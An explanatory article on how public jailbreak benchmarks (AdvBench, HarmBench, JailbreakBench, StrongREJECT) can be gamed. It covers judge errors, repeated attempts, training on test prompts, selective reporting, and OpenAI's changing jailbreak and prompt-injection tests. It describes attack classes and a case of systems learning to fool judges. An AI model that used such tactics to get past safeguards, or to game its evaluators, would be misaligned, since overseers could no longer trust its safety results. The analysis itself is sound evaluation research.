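# Goodhart effects in public jailbreak benchmarks

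## What jailbreak benchmarks measure and why developers cite them

A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI model's safeguards fail under attack. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The benchmark includes forbidden requests, sometimes ready-made attacks, and a rule for deciding which responses count as failures. The result is usually a single number, the attack success rate (ASR), which defenders want to be low.

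Researchers publish much of this material so that others can check and extend their results, but model developers can also read it and optimize directly for a low score. When optimizing for a measure makes it lose its value as evidence, this is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. How vulnerable a jailbreak benchmark is to this effect depends partly on what its score measures.

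### One request through the test

A cake recipe can serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. Suppose a bakery has instructed its chat assistant never to give out the recipe for the house lemon cake. The underlying request asks for the recipe directly, and the assistant declines. The tester then applies an attack, which changes the wording or setting of the request but keeps its aim. An attack from the role-play class, for example, places the same question inside a piece of fiction. This time the assistant answers with ingredients and an oven temperature. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, reads the request and the response and returns 1 if the safeguard failed and 0 if it held. Here the verdict is 1. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of verdicts that are 1.

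The judge is the least reliable part of this process. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge's verdict from the one an ideal expert would give. Testers want the expert's verdict but have only the judge's. If the assistant had merely rephrased the question about the cake, a judge that only searches for refusal phrases would have found none and returned 1, although the tester would have learned nothing about the cake.

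*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages for which models have little training data. Keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language-model judge counted 4 (2.7%) when instructed to score how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

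Judge error can also create a difference between two systems that are equally safe. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The ASR that a tester should expect is then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But one system scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

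### Counting attempts and counting requests

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can draw a refusal now and a full answer a minute later. Testers therefore often try each request several times, and they have to decide what to count. Give the bakery five secret recipes, and let the tester make four attempts at each:

| Request | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Any success? |
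|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon cake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Rye loaf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Plum tart | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cheese scone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ginger biscuit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The same assistant can have three different ASRs, depending on how the tester measures it. Three of the 20 attempts succeeded, or 15% per attempt. Three of the five recipes leaked at least once, or 60% per request. A tester who had stopped after the first try at each recipe would have reported one in five, or 20%.

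In general, for n requests with k attempts at each, and with J(i, t) as the judge's verdict on attempt t at request i:

ASR per attempt = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t)

ASR per request = (1 / n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of test cases, while Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any response to it passes. The gap between the two measures grows quickly with the number of attempts, k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, that chance is about 60% within 90 attempts.

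Published comparisons of jailbreak attacks have gone wrong by allowing different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method could choose from 392 responses per request, while the second had only one. They also gave 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, without using any attack. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for a single try at these requests. With 50 tries each, at a setting that makes the output very random, the rate was 83%. They note that many of the requests were mild, so the 83% rate is weak evidence of danger. But the increase shows that a developer that reports one try per request will look safer than one that reports fifty, even though people who want to misuse a model can usually ask again.

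### Four public benchmarks

AdvBench is the oldest of the four benchmarks most relevant here. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced it to measure the attack the paper proposed. HarmBench, JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024), and StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu et al., *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) followed in the first months of 2024.

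| Benchmark | Size | What stays fixed | Judge | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 harmful strings, 500 harmful instructions | Requests | Exact match for strings; for instructions, whether the model made a reasonable attempt, with human judgment where needed | Requests |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 behaviors, 110 of them with images | Requests, response length, a split into 100 for tuning and 410 for testing | A Llama 2 13B model trained for the task; a separate check for copyrighted text | Requests, code, judge, some attack prompts |
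| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful requests, 100 benign ones on the same topics | Requests, model settings, an archive of attack prompts | Llama-3-70B with written instructions | Requests, attack prompts, responses, judge, leaderboard |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 forbidden requests in six categories | Requests | A language model with a scoring rubric, or a small model trained to imitate it | Requests, code, judge |

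The designers wanted to make research comparable and reproducible. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers and found that one neglected setting, the maximum response length, could change the ASR by up to 30%. Chao and colleagues objected that researchers withheld their attack prompts, kept their code closed, or tested commercial models that changed from month to month. Souly and colleagues wanted better requests and a stricter judge because they thought attack papers exaggerated their success. They counted 24 requests for bomb-making directions among AdvBench's 520 instructions.

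Even so, old requests stay in use for years. AdvBench supplied 18% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench and about a tenth of those in StrongREJECT, and Nguyen and colleagues were still using 50 of its requests in October 2026. A model trained on AdvBench would therefore be tested on some of the same requests in other benchmarks.

The benchmarks disagree about what a failure is. For HarmBench it is enough that the model clearly tries to do the forbidden thing. Computer code that does not run still counts, because the designers wanted to keep a model's skill apart from the strength of its safeguards. StrongREJECT's judge grades how much the response would help an attacker:

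score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT's judge marks whether the model refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with no useful content. A fully convincing answer with a middling specificity rating scores 0.75. A model that complies readily but answers incompetently can therefore look bad on HarmBench and fairly good on StrongREJECT.

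The benchmarks also differ in whether they supply attacks, which matters for optimization. AdvBench and StrongREJECT are lists of requests, and testers bring their own attacks. JailbreakBench also archives finished attack prompts, which anyone can run as a fixed attack set, meaning a list of adversarial prompts chosen before the test and not adapted to the system being tested. Chao and colleagues tested several defenses this way, replaying prompts that had worked on the undefended models. They warned that this is possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

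The designers foresaw some gaming. HarmBench's rules forbid tuning on the 410 test behaviors or on close equivalents. JailbreakBench bars people who submit attacks or defenses from using its judge, and its maintainers flag any defense that makes a model refuse more than 90% of the benign requests. These rules can work within a research community, but they do little to constrain a company that runs the public files on its own model and quotes the result.

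### Three uses of a score

Researchers use attack success rate (ASR) to test whether one attack beats another or whether a defense helps. The level of the score matters little in these comparisons as long as both sides face the same requests, get the same number of tries, and have a judge that misses harmful responses and wrongly flags safe ones, each at the same rate on both sides.

Developers also use scores to catch regressions, which are protections that a new round of training has broken. If last month's model refused 95 of 100 known attacks and this month's refuses 80, the team has something to investigate. Old public prompts are good enough for this purpose, and the team has no incentive to inflate the score. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, lists this kind of continuous feedback as one reason to evaluate models. Its other reasons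 include legal compliance and user trust, which depend on what people outside the company believe.

Developers cite a low attack success rate (ASR) in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report tests and safety measures, as evidence that the model is hard to misuse. They noticed the new benchmarks early. Two months after the preliminary release of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues could already list Google's Gemini 1.5 report among the works that used it.

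Using a benchmark score to support a safety claim requires more than its other uses do, because the claim also covers attacks outside the benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with clinical trials. If 65% of the patients in a trial survived, we can infer that patients in general would do as well only if the trial's patients resemble them. Similarly, a model's refusal of 98 out of 100 benchmark attacks is a test result, and concluding from it that the model resists jailbreaks is an inference about attacks that weren't tested. People who want to misuse a model keep using whichever attacks work, rather than drawing them at random from a benchmark.

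This gap creates the incentive to optimize. A low score may win over customers and reassure regulators, most of whom see only the score. The developer can lower it by strengthening the safeguard in general, but this is slow and can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It can also fix the model's responses to just the listed prompts, and the published number may look the same. A team can do this without being dishonest, since repairing every failure found in testing is its job. Competition among researchers also creates pressure, and Mazeika and colleagues warned that both attackers and defenders would optimize for the metrics. But rival researchers have a motive to rerun a published comparison, while most readers of a system card have neither the time nor the means to rerun its tests.

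In JailbreakBench's first results, one attack template, popular on a website where people shared jailbreaks, worked on 90% of the requests against Vicuna, an open model, and on none against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI had patched the template because it was so well known, but this is a guess, and the template also failed on every request against Llama 2. Blocking a known attack is good practice, but a benchmark made only of that template would have given both OpenAI models a perfect score, even though a different attack succeeded on 93% of the requests against GPT-3.5 and 78% against GPT-4. Chao and colleagues also expected developers to train on their archive of attack prompts, and counted this among the benefits of publishing it, so the same prompts would be used for both testing and training.

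### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, which Goodhart wrote for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia had called, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Central banks had begun to use the money supply to guide policy because it had moved in step with the parts of the economy they cared about. Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it for control. In a later account, reprinted on the blog page *goodharts law* (2018), he recalled that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

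The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later and is broader. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, said that a measure that "becomes a target" also "ceases to be a good measure".

A call center shows how a Goodhart effect works. The manager notices that the best staff have short calls because they solve problems quickly, and sets everyone a target of four minutes. Average call length falls. Some staff have become quicker, but others now transfer difficult callers or hang up on them, so a short call is a much weaker sign of good service than it was before the target.

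For jailbreak benchmarks, the regularity is that a model that refuses known attacks also tends to resist unknown ones. Goodhart's wording identifies what can fail better than Strathern's does, though later writers have distinguished several ways such a link can break. Training on a public list of attacks can weaken the link between the ASR on that list and the model's resistance to other attacks, even though the ASR still correctly measures failures on the list itself.

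## How a benchmark score can improve while the safeguard does not

Suppose a model fails on 40% of the attacks in a public benchmark and on 40% of comparable attacks outside it. The developer trains the model on the public attacks, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls to 1% on the benchmark but only to 38% on the other attacks. These numbers are invented, but anyone who relies on a low score has to consider whether the model improved mainly on the benchmark's own attacks.

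How much safer the model has become depends on the attacker. People who only paste in published attacks used to succeed on 40% of tries and now succeed on 1%, but people who switch to other attacks when the published ones fail still succeed on 38%. If their tries are independent, someone in the second group has a 91% chance of at least one success in five tries, compared with 92% before the training.

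### Average failure and failure under the best attack

A benchmark with a fixed attack set reports an average. If f(a) is the share of requests on which attack a succeeds, and the set contains m attacks, then

average ASR = (1/m) × Σ f(a), over the attacks in the set

An attacker who is free to choose cares about the best attack available:

worst-case ASR = max f(a), over all attacks within the attacker's reach

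The average success rate across attacks can be far lower than the worst case, which is the success rate of the most effective attack. If 99 of 100 attacks never work and the remaining one works on every request, the average is 1% and the worst case is 100%. The attack that works is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

Nobody can measure the worst case directly, because nobody can list every possible attack. A tester can report only the best attack found with a given amount of skill, time and computing power. The average success rate of the benchmark's attacks is easier to measure, and it is a fair estimate of the share of casual attempts that succeed if those attempts resemble the benchmark. But a developer can lower that average by blocking the listed attacks without making the strongest possible attack any less effective.

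A benchmark score can rise in at least four ways without any improvement in the safeguard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three: training on public data that includes the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning a system to its raters' preferences. Research on attack detectors adds a fourth, learning the surface features of known attacks.

### Training on the prompts

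A developer collects public attack prompts, often adds paraphrases, pairs each one with a refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. The model becomes more likely to refuse those prompts and others that it processes in a similar way. It may learn to recognize a harmful aim in many forms, or it may learn little beyond the training prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the refusal of particular wordings "behavioral safety" and a general tendency to avoid harm "structural safety". Either can produce a score of 1% on the prompts used in training.

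Developers may train a model on a benchmark without meaning to. In *Line Goes Up?*, a critique of AI capability tests, Fodor (2025) points out that public benchmarks soon end up in the data developers use to train new models. Even a model that has not memorized the answers can pick up statistical regularities in a benchmark's questions and score higher without becoming more capable. Fodor compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores less predictive of performance on other tasks.

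Jailbreak benchmarks are probably easier to fit than the tests Fodor discusses, because a model can pass on every harmful request by refusing, while each question on a physics test needs a different answer.

### Learning what known attacks look like

Many safeguards include a classifier that flags inputs likely to be attacks. Published attacks often share features unrelated to harm, such as length, formatting or a stock opening phrase. A classifier can do well on public prompts by learning these features and still miss an attack that lacks them.

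In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Fomin trained simple classifiers to detect the attacks from language models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Each classifier was measured by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

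The attack classifiers had partly learned to recognize datasets. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing the dataset was usually enough to label the prompt. Fomin also found that between 28% and 44% of the attack classifiers' most influential internal features were shortcuts, whose predictive value depended on having particular datasets in the training data.

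An AUC of 0.912 is still far above the 0.5 of random guessing, so much of what the classifiers learned carried over. Some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar kinds of attack rather than shortcuts. But ordinary training produced the problem without anyone trying to improve a published score. Commercial and open guardrail models may have the same problem, since those tested in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones.

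### Choosing the most favorable test

A developer can also get a lower score without changing the model at all. Suppose the true ASR is 10%, and the developer runs five tests that are each unbiased but have a standard deviation of 4 points. This is roughly the random error of a test with 56 independent attempts. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five results falls on average 1.163 standard deviations below the true value:

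expected lowest result = 10 − 1.163 × 4 ≈ 5.3%

With ten tests, the lowest result would be about 3.8%. Every result is genuine, but a developer that publishes only the lowest makes the model look about twice as safe as it is. The effect shrinks if the tests share prompts, because their errors then tend to be correlated. It grows if some tests are easier than others.

A benchmark score can also improve without a better safeguard when a developer chooses among versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They found 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and showed with simulations and real submissions that publishing only the best variant inflates the rating. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which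 competes on the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena doesn't measure jailbreaks, and the best-scoring variant may also be a better model, so part of the gain from selection may be real.

### Fitting the system to the judge

If a developer uses a judge's verdicts to train or select a system, the system can score better by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Suppose the bakery assistant from the earlier example learns to begin each reply with an apology and then give the recipe anyway. A judge that searches for refusal phrases will return 0 every time. This can happen without the developer intending it, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores as safe.

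More sophisticated judges can be unreliable too. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that wrap a request in a science-fiction story. A classifier trained on human preferences found no successes in 150 cases, while a language-model judge found 56 (37.3%). A team relying on the classifier would have seen nothing to fix. Nguyen and colleagues had no expert labels for these responses, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate. Fodor describes a more extreme case from research on judges of answer quality, in which a model that gave the same output to every instruction fooled automated judges as advanced as GPT-4 about 80% of the time.

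### The variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. The paper uses "regulator" for the party that relies on the measure.

| Variant | How the link breaks | Closest match here |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a good score also selects for lucky errors | Choosing the most favorable test |
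| Extremal | The system enters conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds | Learning surface features |
| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without a matching change in the goal | Training on the prompts; fitting the judge |
| Adversarial | Another party, with different goals, exploits the regulator's use of the measure | Any of these, when a developer wants to impress outsiders |

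The regressional variant fits test selection closely. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, which is also the assumption behind the 5.3% calculation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players. The variant fits less well if the developer picks a benchmark because its attacks are easy to block, since the benchmarks then differ systematically.

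The extremal variant includes cases in which somebody learns a simplified relationship from limited data and then relies on it elsewhere. A classifier that has learned stock phrases is an example. But Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who reaches unfamiliar conditions by pursuing a high score, whereas with jailbreaks, attackers create those conditions by writing prompts unlike the public ones.

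Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. Training on benchmark prompts usually has some effect beyond the benchmark. In the invented case, it also lowered the ASR on other attacks, though only by 2 points. Fitting the judge is similar to a problem discussed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied models optimized against a learned scorer. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, the scorer may come to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper classifies this as causal and reserves the adversarial label for models that actively manipulate the scorer, which it describes as beyond the models it tested.

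In the adversarial variant, the adversary is the developer, who has an interest in the score, and the regulator is whoever relies on it, such as a customer or a government. People who jailbreak models are not the adversary in this sense because they have no interest in the score, although they are the reason a misleading one is dangerous. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named for a story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A government that granted market access only to models with a low ASR on a public list could create a similar incentive.

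Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. A developer might train on public prompts, tune against a weak judge and then publish the best of several runs.

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

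(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). So zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a success rate of almost 3% per attempt. At 3%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, applied this reasoning to public benchmarks. Finding no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of that size would still find no failures 59.4% of the time. Kaur also argues that critics have gone too far in dismissing such results. Finding no failures on 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 toward a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. Benchmarks of this size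 can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, that the judge catches every success, and that the tested attacks are a fair sample of those the model will face. Independence often fails because many prompts come from the same few templates. If the prompts fall into families of m members with correlation ρ inside each family, the effective number of attempts is about

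n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 100 prompts carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 10%. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert as one trial when the expert bases each message on the previous reply.

Real attackers break these assumptions. They start with attacks that have worked on similar models, revise them after a refusal and share the ones that succeed, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. Repetition alone also helps, as the earlier Llama 2 results showed. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern using a language-model judge. None of 50 harmful requests succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. Some of these successes may be the judge's errors, because selecting the highest-scoring of many responses also selects its false positives. Developers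 can make repetition harder by suspending accounts, which the calculation ignores.

The assumption about fair sampling matters most for Goodhart effects. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts doesn't limit the failure rate on others unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. Training on the test prompts removes that reason. In the invented case, the model failed on 40% of the listed attacks before training and had practically no chance of a clean result in 100 attempts. A robust model that failed on 1% of all attacks would have had a 37% chance, so a clean result would have been strong evidence of robustness. After training, the invented model also fails on 1% of the listed attacks and has the same 37% chance. A clean result no longer distinguishes the two models, even though the invented model fails on 38% of other attacks.

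### Reusing a test set

Developers can overfit to a test without seeing its contents, by using its scores to guide their decisions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and a leaderboard shows how well they match hidden answers.

If participants fix k systems before they see any scores, reuse does little harm. The probability that at least one score on n test items is wrong by more than ε is at most

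2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For a benchmark of 400 randomly sampled items, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that one system's score is within about 7 points of its true value. For 100 systems at once, the margin grows only to about 10 points. This guarantee no longer applies when participants use earlier scores to design later submissions. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this by submitting random answers, keeping the sets that scored better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The combined answers did well on the 4,000 items behind the leaderboard but no better than chance on 8,000 others. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items used for scoring.

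The Ladder algorithm limits overfitting to a leaderboard by showing participants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. This keeps the leaderboard's error to the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples, so even many submissions add little error. Participants with several accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

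The Ladder, a leaderboard method that limits what participants can learn from scores, does not protect a public jailbreak benchmark. Developers who have the prompts already know that the model should refuse them, so they can train on the prompts directly.

### Evidence that reuse can be harmless

Reusing a test set has sometimes done little damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original process for collecting and labeling the photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If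 researchers had mainly been fitting the old test set, later classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder. When they instead selected the images whose labels human annotators agreed on most, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out overfitting that lowered every classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Blum and Hardt offer one possible reason such overfitting is mild. Researchers who only check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

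There are good reasons to doubt that this result carries over to jailbreaks. Image researchers mostly used the test set to choose between systems trained on other images, whereas a developer can train on jailbreak prompts directly. In the invented case, a 39-point gain on the old attacks came with a 2-point gain on the others, a ratio of about 0.05, compared with 1.1 in the image study. The new photographs also came from the same website and a similar period as the old ones, a setting Recht and colleagues called "benign". Nobody had chosen those photographs to defeat a classifier, whereas attackers search for whatever makes a model fail.

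Even if models ranked the same on new jailbreak prompts as on the public ones, the ranking would be of limited use. It would help a customer choose the safer of two models, provided that neither developer had trained harder on the public prompts. But a claim that a model is hard to misuse depends on how often it fails, which a ranking doesn't show. ImageNet classifiers lost more than 10 points of accuracy on a new test set, even without an adversary.

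The study offers critics of jailbreak benchmarks a useful warning that a model may do worse on new prompts because they are harder, rather than because it overfitted to the old ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare several models, ideally including one that was never trained on the public prompts.

### Blocking known attacks and catching regressions

A developer could accept all of this and still defend training on public attacks. Published attacks cost nothing to copy, so they are probably the ones most people try first. Suppose 90% of attempts on the invented model use them. Then the training reduces the overall success rate from 40% to

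0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 38% = 4.7%

This is a large improvement, and people who want to get around the safeguard have to spend time finding another attack. It would be irresponsible to leave a known attack open just to preserve a benchmark's value as a measurement.

However, the 90% share is unlikely to last once people notice that the published attacks have stopped working. If half of those using them switch to other attacks, the share falls to 45% and the overall success rate rises to about 21%. The most determined people will probably switch first, and they are the ones a developer should worry about most. Developers still have good reason to block known attacks and to report that those attacks now fail, but this doesn't justify citing the same score as evidence that the model resists attacks in general.

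The developer can also point out that a fixed attack set is a sound regression test. Because the prompts stay the same, a rise in the attack success rate can't come from harder prompts, so a rise too large to be chance is a useful warning.

Passing a regression test built from public attacks is less informative once the team has trained on those attacks. Suppose the next update raises the attack success rate on other attacks from 38% to 50% but leaves it at 1% on the public ones. The regression test would not detect the change. To catch it, the team would also need to test on attacks it never uses for training.

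## Saturation and replacement of jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system cards

As its jailbreak tests stopped distinguishing between its models, OpenAI moved from known jailbreaks to attacks written by its own AI models. It made this change between December 2024 and September 2026, and also changed its metric during that period. OpenAI usually reports the share of attacks that fail, so a higher score is better, and 0.97 corresponds to an attack success rate (ASR) of 3%.

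### StrongREJECT from o1 to GPT-5

The system card for o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, describes four tests of resistance to known jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2024). One used jailbreaks from ChatGPT traffic, and another used jailbreaks from red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A third combined publicly known jailbreaks with OpenAI's own test requests, and the fourth was StrongREJECT.

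For StrongREJECT, OpenAI used goodness@0.1, which measures a model's safety against only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each request. If a tester tries 30 techniques on one request and three draw a harmful answer, the model is safe in 90% of the attempts, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because only those three count. OpenAI published the results of all four tests only as a chart, and wrote that o1 improved on the older GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT.

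Four months later, OpenAI (2025) kept two of the tests in the card for o3 and o4-mini. On jailbreaks from human red-teamers, o3 scored 1 and o4-mini 0.99. On StrongREJECT they scored 0.97 and 0.96, and o1 scored 0.97. OpenAI didn't explain why it had dropped the other tests. It reported the StrongREJECT result as the share of outputs that were not unsafe and didn't mention the worst tenth. If that share covers all techniques, it is an average and can hide a single technique that works on most requests.

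By August 2025, OpenAI was using the name StrongREJECT for a different test. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its own refusal tests and had its own policy graders judge the answers. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored between 0.995 and 0.999 in four categories of harm. The older o3, which had scored 0.97 in April, now scored between 0.985 and 0.995. o3's rise could have come from the new requests, the graders or updates to o3 itself, since OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model.

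GPT-4o's scores show most clearly that this test is easy. They ranged from 0.937 to 0.981, meaning the model resisted at least 93% of attacks, although OpenAI had presented it eight months earlier as clearly weaker than o1 against jailbreaks. GPT-5's successors could gain at most half a percentage point in any category.

### The standard test and the Production Benchmarks

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called its standard test of disallowed content saturated, but it did not say this of this jailbreak test. The standard test consists of harmful requests without a jailbreak, and GPT-4o had already scored 0.99 on it in the o1 card. On a harder set from the same period, GPT-4o scored 0.713, while o1 and o3 both scored 0.92. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that the standard test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" and that it planned to stop publishing the results.

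Its replacement, the Production Benchmarks, consists of multi-turn conversations modeled on real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so low scores are partly a result of the design. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, gives the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking a score of 0.790 for harassment. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.95% of the same model's outputs on ordinary ChatGPT traffic would comply with policy in that category. Both figures may be right, since they differ by 21 points because OpenAI chose the prompts differently. Neither measures how well the model resists a determined attacker.

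### A multi-turn test replaces StrongREJECT

OpenAI used the StrongREJECT-based test until March 2026. Before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking, it replaced the test with one derived from red-teaming exercises, which it described as more challenging. In the new test, an attacker converses with the model, probes it, adapts to its replies and escalates. Because the attacks aren't a fixed set, a model can't pass just by recognizing published prompts.

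OpenAI also changed the metric to the worst-case defender success rate, which it defined most fully six months later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The defender succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts allowed to the attacker. "Worst case" covers only the attempts that the tester made.

This metric can separate models that score almost the same on the old one, because small differences compound over repeated attempts. Per-attempt scores of 0.995 and 0.999, the two ends of GPT-5's range, differ by less than half a percentage point, but over 100 independent attempts they become 61% and 90%. Judge errors compound too. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, a flawless model would also score 90% at 100 attempts. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI acknowledged that a high attacker budget tests the grader as well as the model.

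OpenAI published the March results only as a chart and described a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, then a smaller one to GPT-5.4. The first gain is fairly good evidence of a real change. OpenAI adopted the test after releasing GPT-5.2, so it is unlikely to have tuned that model to the published score, though it may have trained on findings from the same red-teaming. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.5 in April. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, read the chart of those results as showing a slight decline from GPT-5.4.

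OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that, for the July models, the test targets the model alone, without the full set of classifiers and other safeguards that protect the deployed product. An attack that succeeds in the test may therefore not work in ChatGPT.

### Prompt-injection tests that came from training data

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card also states that two prompt injection tests were "splits of the data we used for training" and did not represent the model's ability to generalize to new attacks. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as an email, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks the model's safeguards. One test covered connectors, which link the model to services like email, and the other covered function calls, through which the model uses software tools.

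A split is a portion of a dataset. The wording doesn't make clear whether the model had trained on the test attacks themselves or on others from the same collection. Either way, the scores measure how well the model handles attacks from a familiar source. Fomin's attack classifiers had the same advantage when tested on datasets they had trained on, and did worse on datasets left out of training.

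On the connector test, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.971 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.998. Without the disclosure, a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had almost eliminated the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, and the prompt-injection section of its card does not repeat the warning. Commenting on that card, thezvi called 99.8% "way too high to represent a realistic test" and complained that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring. The suspicion was reasonable, and OpenAI had already given the explanation in March.

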